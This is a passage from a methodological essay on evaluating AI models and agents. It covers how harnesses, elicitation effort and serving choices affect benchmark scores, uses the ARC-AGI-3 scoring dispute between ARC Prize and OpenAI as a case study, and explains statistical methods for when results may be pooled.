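M is the variance from the models themselves, T is the variance from some models suiting some tasks, H is the variance from some models suiting some agents, and R is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, n, grows, T/n and R/(n × a) shrink towards zero, but H/a stays the same because it depends only on the number of agents, a. If M and H are equal and the evaluator uses two agents, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks are used. With six agents, the limit rises to 0.86.

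In the leaderboard data, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks, and an infinite supply of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability for ranking complete model-agent pairs was between 0.94 and 0.99. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since an agent's effect counts as noise when ranking models but as a real difference when ranking pairs.

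Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two agents would rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific computing. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three agents. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58. An evaluator can rely on the general finding that agents matter far more on some benchmarks than on others, but the figure for any one benchmark isn't settled.

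### A two-by-two example

Birch beat Alder in both harnesses, so the interaction between model and harness changed only the size of Birch's lead. A stronger interaction can change which model wins. Suppose two other invented models, X and Y, each attempt the same 400 tasks in a plain harness and then inside an application that lets the evaluator swap the model.

| | Plain harness | Application |
|---|---|---|
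| Model X | 50 | 60 |
| Model Y | 58 | 55 |

Each cell on its own supports a claim about one combination, such as "X in the application solves 60% of these tasks". The left column supports the claim that Y beats X by eight points in the plain harness, and the right column that X beats Y by five points in the application. Reading across, the application adds ten points to X and takes three from Y. Perhaps the application's makers wrote its instructions for X, or Y handles its tools badly. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

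(60 − 50) − (55 − 58) = 10 + 3 = 13 points

Suppose a published table gives only two scores, 60 for X in the application and 58 for Y in the plain harness. As with Alder and Birch, the model's share of the gap depends on the order of the swaps. Starting from Y in the plain harness, replacing Y with X changes the score by −8 points if the evaluator does it before adding the application, and by +5 if she does it afterward. A reader therefore cannot tell from the two published scores even which model is better.

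Averaging over the whole table doesn't support a general verdict. X averages 55 and Y 56.5, so Y looks slightly better, but no one will use either model in an average of two harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, splits the variation in such a table into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. By this method, the model accounts for 4% of the variation in these four scores, the harness for 22% and the interaction for 74%. Because each cell has only one run, the interaction share also includes chance differences between runs, so an evaluator who wants to use these percentages has to repeat the runs.

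She also needs enough tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If she treats the four scores as independent, the interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 2.5²), or 5 points, and a 95% interval from about 3 to 23. X's five-point lead in the application has a 95% interval from about −2 to 12. She can therefore be fairly confident that the application suits X better than Y, but she doesn't know which model scores higher in it.

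### Whether a closed model has a score of its own

The evaluator could fill in all four cells because she could run both models in both setups. She cannot separate a model with private weights from the way its developer serves it, so Stenstrom and colleagues hold that such a model has no score of its own. An evaluator can therefore compare it with an open model only by treating the open model as a served system too.

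The argument also applies to open models such as Birch. Someone who runs Birch on her own machines has to choose a precision and a length limit, so her score belongs to Birch under those choices. Stenstrom and colleagues accept this and describe any model-only score for an open model as the score of a reference configuration under the model's name. Because she has Birch's weights, she can change the configuration and measure how much the score changes. She can't do this with Alder, so the size of its serving effect remains unknown.

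Many evaluators would reply that a documented default endpoint is close enough. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes tests of bare models in their default configuration. The International Network asks evaluators to record the provider, any known serving details, and whether safeguards are on, but does not ask them to control the hardware. Stenstrom and colleagues also concede that they found no documented case of a published benchmark that attributed a limit of the serving route to the model, although leaderboards don't keep the records needed to find one.

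Whether the default is close enough depends on the size of the gap. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 20 points on short questions, and the evaluator thinks serving could move either score by at most four points. In the worst case, serving explains eight points of the gap and the weights account for the other 12. If Alder leads by only five points, serving could explain the whole lead. She can check the four-point limit for Birch by serving the model in several ways, but she has to assume it for Alder. That assumption is reasonable for short text questions, and a developer has good reason to serve its own model well. It would be too risky for long tasks with many images, since scores for Qwen3.6-27B in the IB² study spanned 42 points across three hosts.

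A score from a default endpoint can also overstate what the weights can do on their own. Cruz and Aji point out that an endpoint may pass requests through undisclosed components, and a hidden tool or second model could raise the score. An endpoint may also include filters. Claude Fable 5 at its usual endpoint is not a bare model by MLCommons' definition, because Anthropic's classifiers can block a request.

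So the practical reply holds for large gaps on easy tasks, and the stricter argument holds for small gaps and for anything hidden filters could affect. Cruz and Aji would run open models themselves, accept closed ones through endpoints with a promised version, and report the two groups as different levels of assurance. Labelling the levels is sensible, but the two groups can share one ranking if the question is which served model does better.

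### What to test for each purpose

| Purpose | What to test | What to rank | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a finished product | The application as users reach it, on the buyer's kind of task | Complete packages, with the same tasks, marking and cost limit | X in the application (60) ahead of Y in the plain harness (58) |
| Choosing a model for an existing application | Each model inside that application | Models within the application | X ahead of Y, 60 to 55 |
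| Tracking capability | Each model in at least two unchanged harnesses | Models within each harness, with no overall order where the harnesses disagree | No overall winner |
| Assessing safety | The application with its filters, and the model with as few as the developer will allow | Applications with applications, models with models | None, since the scores measure ability |
| Crediting a developer | For the model's developer, several models in one agent; for the agent's, one model in several agents | Only systems that share the other part | The application adds ten points to X and costs Y three |

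The rankings in the last column still need intervals that exclude zero, and with 400 tasks neither of the two buyers' rankings would pass.

A safety assessor needs both tests because the one with filters estimates what users will encounter, while the one without them estimates what happens if a filter fails or another company builds on the same model with weaker filters. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to ask which risks emerge when guardrails fail, and to name in advance the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score. If the developer refuses access without filters, the assessor should report the unfiltered model as untested instead of substituting the application's result.

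Credit for a score is hardest to assign when one company makes both the model and the agent. OpenAI can claim the full 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI as a package, but a claim about the model should rest on comparisons inside Terminus 2, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%, about two points below Claude Fable 5. GLM 5.1 appears only in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. It scored 58.7%, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.7 in the same agent. That is a fair ranking of the two models within Claude Code, but without results from a second agent, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the fit between agent and model.

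## Closed and open elicitation

Running every model in one harness may favour the model that the harness suits, but letting each developer bring its own harness may reward the developer who worked on it longest. Tests of computer hardware have the same problem, and MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, deals with it by running two contests.

### Two divisions in hardware testing

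MLPerf is MLCommons' family of speed benchmarks for the chips and software that run AI models. In the data-centre tests described in *MLPerf Inference*, a standard program sends requests to each system in a set pattern and measures how fast the system handles them. Every benchmark also has a fixed dataset and a quality target, so a company can't win by returning fast but poor answers.

Companies that enter the Closed division must use the same model as MLCommons' reference version, though they may rewrite the code to suit their own chips. In the Open division, they may retrain the model or use a different one. A chip maker that swaps in a smaller model and doubles its speed can therefore enter the Open division, but readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the chip. The hardware and its software are the tested factor in the Closed division, and the model is part of the fixed context.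 An evaluation of AI capability usually tests the model and keeps the hardware and its software fixed.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to publish a comparison of two results only if they come from the same benchmark and scenario (the pattern of requests), in versions that MLCommons lists as compatible. The company may not compare an MLPerf result with one from outside MLPerf. It must state any difference in version, division, availability category, number of chips or MLCommons verification in the main text, table or figure, not just in a footnote. If it compares an Open result with a Closed one, it must also identify every way in which the Open result would fail to qualify as Closed.

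These rules are looser than the comparison classes described earlier. One of MLCommons' example sentences calls a system with eight chips "faster than" a system with sixteen chips from a different availability category. The sentence is acceptable because it states both differences, but readers still have to work out how much they matter. MLCommons can enforce the rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark. A company that breaks them has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can publicly name it, bar it from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

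### What each kind of elicitation estimates

Write s(m, e) for the score that model m would get with elicitation procedure e. Closed elicitation picks one procedure, e₀, and estimates

s(m, e₀)

for every model. Open elicitation sets limits that define a collection of permitted procedures, E, and estimates

max s(m, e), over all e in E

which is the best score that any permitted procedure could draw from the model. If e₀ is one of the permitted procedures, the open value can't be lower than the closed one.

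Nobody can try every permitted procedure, so an open score is the best result that somebody found, and it tends to rise with the time and money spent looking. The estimand should therefore include the amount of effort, along with the tasks and the number of attempts. Another team could check the claim that "Birch solves 69% of these tasks after 20 hours of tuning," but not the claim that "Birch solves 69% when properly elicited."

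The evaluator has to settle the same eight items for both kinds.

| Item | Closed elicitation | Open elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One text for all systems | Who may change the text, and what they may not put in it |
| Tools | One list, with versions | The permitted tools, and whether entrants may write their own |
| Reasoning effort | One setting, or every setting reported | Any setting within the budget |
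| Attempts | One number, and how they are combined | The same number, since extra attempts raise any score |
| Tokens and money | A limit per task | A limit per task, and another for tuning |
| Context management | What the harness keeps, shortens and discards | The permitted methods, and whether all customers can use them |
| Tuning time | None once the procedure is fixed | Hours per system |
| Who tunes | The evaluator, before choosing the systems if possible | The developer, the evaluator or both, by the same rule for every system |

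Reasoning effort is harder to equalize than a limit on tokens or money, because "high" at one developer may mean ten times as much intermediate work as "high" at another. The last entry matters in closed elicitation too. If the evaluator developed her prompt by trying it on Alder, she has tuned it for Alder, even though every model then receives the same words.

Official guidance on these choices is still at an early stage. *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft on which NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026, covers both language models and agents. It groups its practices into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The choice between closed and open elicitation affects all three stages. The guidance will be voluntary. NIST notes that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources,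 but that they can't meet every evaluation objective. It also asked commenters which of the draft's practices are already established and which are only emerging.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its original rule

A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how much can depend on context management, one row of the table. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, had released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players start without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration, keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

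The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score by how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure comes from good but not exceptional testers. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model won 30% of the games. Because of the square, a model that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again loses credit quickly.

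The version of the paper dated 20 April 2026 sets out a closed procedure for the official leaderboard. Every model receives the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game and should try to win. The tester supplies no tools, ends a level once the model has used five times the typical human number of actions, and never reports scores from the public games. The paper describes this as testing without a harness, but some software still had to determine what the model saw at each turn, and the prompt tells the model that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under this procedure.

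ARC Prize had two reasons for the strictness. When it began certifying scores in November 2025, it complained that developers and third parties used different prompts and selections of tasks, which made their results impossible to compare. The new benchmark was also easy to exploit. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. An open contest on those games, with no limit on what a harness may contain, would therefore measure nothing about the models.

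The foundation also hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. That conclusion is too strong for these two results, because neither game is among the three that the paper says the researchers built for. The results show that a harness can help a lot in one game and not at all in another, which is still a good reason to keep harnesses out of a test of general ability. ARC Prize gave harness builders a separate community leaderboard, where they report their own scores.

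### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games under the official procedure. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. On 29 July, OpenAI published its explanation of Sol's low score, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply. According to OpenAI, the official software discarded this reasoning after every action. The game record kept Sol's past moves and the brief notes with them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so Sol had to work the game out again at each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages.

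OpenAI's engineers kept Sol's private reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. OpenAI offers both settings to any developer and uses them in its own products. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about one sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

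This account also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, lists beating a level without learning the game from it as one of three common ways the two models failed. OpenAI says this analysis prompted its own, and that much of the similar confusion it saw in Sol came from settings in the harness. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will often look as if it cannot learn. The May analysis covered different models, so OpenAI's experiment doesn't refute it, but the experiment does show that a reader of such logs can mistake the harness's effect for a weakness of the model.

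The experiment is good evidence that the official procedure understated what Sol can do in OpenAI's products, because it used the same model and games and varied the context settings. However, OpenAI ran it after seeing a disappointing score. It also gave no result for a rival model with equivalent settings, so the experiment provides no evidence about which company's model is better.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Those scores come from different games and different harnesses. Nobody can adjust for the difference in games, because ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The April paper calls the public games materially easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Under the official procedure, Sol scored 13.3% on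 the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the April paper's description.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Its co-founder, François Chollet, moved closer to OpenAI's position. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were available to every customer and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he would accept if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

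According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude interface already offered. If so, the common procedure didn't give the two companies' models the same conditions, and the evidence for ranking Opus 5 above Sol would be weaker than it looks.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next flagship under two conditions. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

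| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

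The two headline scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. At equal effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, so a larger budget can't explain their higher scores. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so we can't tell whether that difference is real or due to chance.

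A limit of $20,000 a run would have removed two thirds of these results, leaving four adapter results and no Standard ones. The policy sets the cap at $10,000. All twelve runs exceeded it, and the announcement doesn't explain the exception. The cap never suited this benchmark well, since the April paper had already put the cost of a full evaluation at tens of thousands of dollars.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Many news reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Not everyone made it. On launch day, Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*,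 led with the Standard score, and the software developer Simon Willison gave both scores with their costs on his weblog.

The scores fit into the two-by-two layout used earlier for Alder and Birch, with one cell missing.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92.1 points. If we change the model first and then the harness, moving down the left column and then across, the model accounts for 54.9 of those points and the harness for 37.2. To change the harness first, we would need Sol's score with the adapter. If that score were 40%, the harness would account for 32.2 points and the model for 59.9. If it were 80%, the harness would account for 72.2 and the model for 19.9. We can't use OpenAI's 38.3% for this score because it comes from the public games.

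Under the comparison rules set out earlier, the published pairs sort as follows.

| Pair | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 62.7% and Sol 7.8% | Rank | Same games, both in the Standard harness; the model is the tested factor |
| Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8% | Side by side | Same games, different harnesses |
| Astra 98.6% and Astra 62.7% | Rank | Same model, games and effort; the harness is the tested factor |
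| Sol 38.3% and Sol 13.3% | Rank | Same model and games; the context settings are the tested factor |
| Sol 38.3% and Opus 5 30.2% | Do not compare | Different games |
| Astra 99.9% and Opus 5 30.2% | Side by side | Same games, different harnesses |

The first verdict assumes that ARC Prize's standard software stayed the same between the two tests. The last pair needs particular caution because TNW reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

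An MLPerf-style rule would have allowed the popular headline only if it included the test conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with retained reasoning and summarised histories, while Sol scored 7.8% in a harness that discarded its reasoning and deleted old messages. Few readers who knew this would credit the whole difference to the new model.

### Whether the rule came before the results

Among the dated texts, the earliest to name two harnesses is the announcement of 3 September, which contains Astra's scores and a promise to report both conditions "going forward". The April paper has one official procedure, with harness results reported elsewhere, and The Decoder described the same arrangement when the benchmark launched in March. A copy of ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* from 25 July doesn't mention two harnesses. By 9 September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explained the two harnesses, and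 the testing policy now refers readers to the Astra announcement for the distinction.

ARC Prize published the rule together with the first results it applied to. Chollet had stated the principle behind it weeks earlier, in his reply to OpenAI, so ARC Prize probably didn't invent the second condition to suit Astra. But he didn't say which features would count, whether the new score would replace the old one or appear beside it, or how many effort levels testers would run. ARC Prize may have settled these details privately before it saw Astra's scores. A dated note in August would have shown this, but nothing in the published record does.

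The consequences were limited because ARC Prize kept the Standard result, put both scores in the same summary, and published the results for every effort level it ran. Readers who preferred the original rule could still find the score that followed it. If ARC Prize had moved its leaderboard to the adapter without doing this, the jump from Sol to Astra would have combined a new model with a new procedure, and readers couldn't have separated their effects using the public figures.

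### Handicaps and advantages

OpenAI's best argument is that a common harness is not necessarily neutral. It trains its models to rely on their earlier private reasoning, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for and in which few customers use them. A model trained to write everything important into its visible replies would lose much less. The official procedure therefore measured the ability to work out a game together with the ability to write useful notes about it. Part of Astra's improvement over Sol in the Standard harness may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes for their precision and density, and described a shorthand that the model invented to track objects and plan moves.

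The reasons that ARC Prize gave in April don't rule out retained reasoning either. They apply to harnesses that contain strategies for the benchmark or were built with knowledge of its games. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning adds no information about the games, so the procedure was stricter than its justification required. In the April paper, ARC Prize even predicted that the best general ideas from independent harnesses would end up inside the developers' own services, and conceded that a model might already be using tools behind its interface, where testers couldn't see them.

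ARC Prize's case for keeping the Standard harness is also sound. Once each developer brings its own context features, the evaluation tests the model and those features together. One company's summaries may be better than another's because its engineers worked on them longer. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between served systems, but it is a poor way to find out whether models have become better at learning. ARC Prize also believes that a system with general intelligence should manage with visible notes alone, and only the Standard harness tests that.

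A developer could also build a benchmark-specific trick into a feature that is formally open to all customers. Chollet's two conditions (nobody developed the setting for this benchmark, and everyone can use it) are a good defence, but testers can check only the second from outside. They have to take the developer's word for the first, or find that the setting also helps on unrelated tasks. Retained reasoning meets the conditions more easily than most features would, because OpenAI already used it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

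Evaluators need to distinguish context management from tools just as carefully. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let the model write and run code. Astra built a maze solver and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with its human baseline, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. An evaluator who allows "provider features" without listing them could easily allow a code interpreter by accident.

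Most evaluators would do well to follow the course ARC Prize eventually took, but publish the rule first. They would run every system under a common procedure and again under a declared open one, and rank systems only within each. If they can run only one, the choice depends on what they want to learn. Tracking progress across several years of models requires the closed procedure, because next year's engineers will tune better than this year's. To estimate how much damage a model could do in skilled hands, evaluators need the open one, since a low closed score may only mean that the harness limited the model.

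### A rule for equal effort

Open elicitation is fair only if the systems receive comparable effort. The invented figures below show the share of tasks that Alder and Birch would solve after different amounts of tuning. They are long-run rates, so the differences are not due to chance.

| Hours of tuning | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 | 65% | 64% |
| 20 | 67% | 69% |
| 40 | 68% | 72% |

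Alder's developer spends 40 hours on elicitation, and the evaluator, who is short of time, spends ten on Birch. The published table shows Alder ahead, 68 to 64. When each system gets 40 hours, Birch leads 72 to 68, so the unequal effort had reversed the order.

Even with equal effort, the ranking depends on the number of hours. Alder leads at zero and ten hours, and Birch leads at 20 and 40. The evaluator therefore has to choose the number of hours that suits the question. The 20-hour row is the relevant one for a company that plans to spend two or three working days setting up a model, and the zero-hour row for one that will use the model as it comes.

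A written rule for 20 hours might read as follows:

1. Every system starts from its developer's documented default settings.
2. The same two engineers spend 20 hours on each system, in four sessions of five hours, and rotate through all the systems before starting the next round of sessions.
3. They use the same 100 development tasks for every system. None of these tasks appears in the test.
4. They may spend up to $500 per system on model use while tuning.
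5. They may change prompts, reasoning effort and any context setting that all customers can use. They may not add new tools, or any code or text that refers to particular tasks.
6. After the last session, they freeze every configuration. Each system then makes one attempt at each of the 400 test tasks, at a cost of no more than $1 per task.
7. The report gives the hours, the number of configurations tried and the money spent on each system, with its score under the default settings beside the tuned one.

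The second step uses rotation because engineers learn as they work. If they finished Alder before starting Birch, Birch would benefit from the tricks they had discovered while working on Alder.

The development tasks keep lucky prompt choices from inflating test scores. Suppose two systems are equally good, each solving 70% of the tasks whatever the prompt. On 400 tasks, the standard error of a score is 2.3 points. Scores from different prompts are correlated because the prompts are tested on the same tasks. If the correlation is 0.5, the scores for one system's prompts vary around their common level with a standard deviation of about 2.3 × √0.5, or 1.6 points. With normally distributed scores, the best of 20 prompts is on average 1.87 standard deviations above that level, and the best of two is 0.56 above it. If one team tries 20 prompts on the test itself and the other tries two, luck adds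 about 3.0 points to the first team's score and 0.9 to the second's. The first team's system then leads by about two points on average, although neither system is better. If the engineers choose prompts on separate tasks, this advantage disappears because the chosen prompts are scored on new questions.

The money limit can conflict with the limit on hours. If one pass through the development tasks costs $25 with Alder and $5 with Birch, $500 buys 20 passes for Alder and 100 for Birch. A buyer may think this is fair, since a cheaper model is cheaper to tune. A researcher who wants to compare the models' potential should give each the same number of passes and let the spending differ. The rule should specify which limit takes priority, because the engineers will probably reach one well before the other.

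Developers know their own systems best, so they could do the tuning themselves. But a large company can assign its most experienced people to those 20 hours, while an open model may have no one to tune it. The evaluator can let each developer submit a configuration, have her own engineers produce another under the rule, and use the development tasks to choose between them. She has to offer this to every developer and say what happens if one declines. For an open model without a sponsor, she might invite a company that hosts it to submit a configuration.

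No rule of this kind can equalise the work done before tuning for the evaluation begins. OpenAI trained its models to use retained reasoning long before anyone tuned them for ARC-AGI-3, and a developer that sells a coding tool has usually spent months fitting its model to that tool. Starting from the documented defaults lets each system keep the benefit of that work. This is right for deciding which system to use, because the customer gets the benefit too. To find out which model learns better, the evaluator can add a harness that none of the developers has worked with and check whether the models rank in the same order.

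## When results may be pooled

An evaluator usually ends a project with several results for each system, such as repeat runs, runs at a second host, a batch from last spring, and scores on five benchmarks. Readers want one number, and averaging results that measure the same thing reduces noise. But if the results measure different things, their average can put two systems in the wrong order even when every result is correct.

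### How a total can reverse an order

Suppose that systems A and B each attempt 100 tasks, sometimes with tools and sometimes without.

| | With tools | Without tools | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 54 of 90 (60%) | 63 of 100 |
| System B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 77 of 100 |

System A leads system B by ten points both with and without tools, yet B leads by 14 points overall. This happens because the tasks are easier with tools, and B had tools for 90 of its attempts while A had them for only ten. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It could happen without any dishonesty, for example, if A's connection to the tools failed for most of the week and the evaluator let the run continue without them.

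A significance test on the totals would not reveal that B scored lower in both conditions. If she treats the two totals as independent, B's lead has a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 27 points. The interval excludes zero, so she would report the lead as statistically significant.

The remedy is to stratify by scoring each condition separately, then combining the scores with the same weights for both systems. With equal weights, A scores 75% and B 65%. If customers use tools for 30% of their tasks, the weighted scores are 69% and 59%. Because A leads by ten points in both conditions, it leads by ten points under any shared weights. If A led with tools and B led without them, the winner would depend on the weights, so the evaluator has to choose them before she sees the scores.

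Stratifying doesn't make up for sparse data. Two of the four cells contain only ten attempts each, so A's lead under equal weights has a 95% interval from about −9 to 29. These results don't support ranking either system first. Running both systems equally often in each condition would have prevented the reversal and given a more precise estimate.

### Repeat runs of one system

Averaging repeat runs assumes that they differ only by chance. To protect this assumption, the evaluator can use Stenstrom and colleagues' hash check, which allows a run to be extended only if the plan is identical. The plan lists the tasks, the exact text of every request, the system's configuration, the source files and the harness rules. Their software also checks each finished task against its own hash and rejects duplicates and tasks outside the plan.

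They also forbid replacing the results of single tasks in a finished run. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of solving each task, and the evaluator reruns only the tasks it failed and keeps the new answers. Its expected score rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 91%, although the system hasn't improved. If she reruns all the tasks and averages the two complete runs, the expected score stays at 70%.

Matching hashes show that she asked for the same thing twice, but the endpoint may have changed between runs, so she should also check that the scores agree. In the earlier example of two runs on 400 tasks, the standard error was 1.6 points, so a six-point difference is a reason to investigate before averaging the scores.

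Five runs of 400 tasks do not carry as much information as one run of 2,000 tasks. For n questions and r runs, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(n × r)

where B is the variance between questions in the system's long-run success rate, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a system scores 70%, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. The table gives the standard errors on 400 questions for the two targets introduced earlier, generalized accuracy (on all similar questions) and benchmark accuracy (on these questions only).

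| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |

An evaluator who treated the five runs as 2,000 separate questions would calculate 1.0 point, which is too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy.

NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state a statistical model of their results, and it demonstrates generalized linear mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer are the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it estimates each system's ability as a fixed quantity but treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says that these models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler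 methods, with narrower intervals. The mixed models also require more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check.

A mixed model can also show whether more runs or more questions would help. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. According to NIST, the AI models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic set, and extra questions for the table set.

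Such statistical models can handle several test conditions at once. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares answers with and without search, and gives each prompt its own baseline in the model so that repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) describes how to add to the model a property of the test data, such as how readable a sentence is, and its interaction with the system. A strong interaction is a reason not to pool, because one system may do better on easy sentences and the other on hard ones.

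### Runs on different endpoints

An evaluator who averages results from several hosts assumes either that the hosts all perform equally well or that someone wants to know the average. The three Qwen3.6-27B scores in the IB² study average 52.2, at least ten points away from each host's score. That gap supports Stenstrom and colleagues' rule against pooling across hosts.

Smaller differences call for a test. Statisticians who combine separate medical trials use Cochran's Q to check whether the results vary more than chance would explain. Give each result xᵢ, with standard error sᵢ, the weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so that precise results count for more. Then

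x̄ = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ and Q = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If k results differ only by chance, Q averages k − 1. The related measure I² estimates the share of the variation that chance does not explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if that is negative

Suppose the evaluator divides 1,600 tasks at random among four hosts of Birch, and the hosts score 70%, 71%, 69% and 62%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the average is 68%. The squared distances from the average are 4, 9, 1 and 36, so Q = 50/2.3², or 9.5. With four results, chance alone would produce a Q above 7.8 only 5% of the time. I² is (9.5 − 3)/9.5, or 68%.

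She can still calculate either of two kinds of average. A fixed-effect average assumes that all four hosts have the same true score and that their measured scores differ only by chance. Here it is 68%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A random-effects average assumes that the true scores vary, and estimates the mean of the population of hosts from which these four came. It is also 68%, but its standard error is 2.0 points because it allows for a spread of about 3.4 points between hosts.

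The fixed-effect and random-effects averages differ when the samples differ in size. If the fourth host had handled 3,600 tasks and still scored 62%, the fixed-effect average would fall to 64.2%, because the largest sample would get most of the weight. The random-effects average would be 67.7%, because it gives the hosts nearly equal weight. The random-effects average could help a buyer whose intermediary will assign one of many similar hosts, but a buyer who can choose a host needs the four separate scores.

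With three or four results, Q often misses real differences, so a low value doesn't prove that the hosts are the same. With very large samples, it can detect a difference too small to matter, so the evaluator should also look at the spread in points. Q also assumes independent errors. If all four hosts had attempted the same tasks, an easy or hard set of tasks would have raised or lowered all their scores together, and Q would have been too small. Comparing the hosts task by task, or using a mixed model, avoids that problem.

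### Results from different periods

Scores from March and September can be pooled only if the system, the tasks and the marking all stayed the same. An endpoint's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that human judges' standards also change over time.

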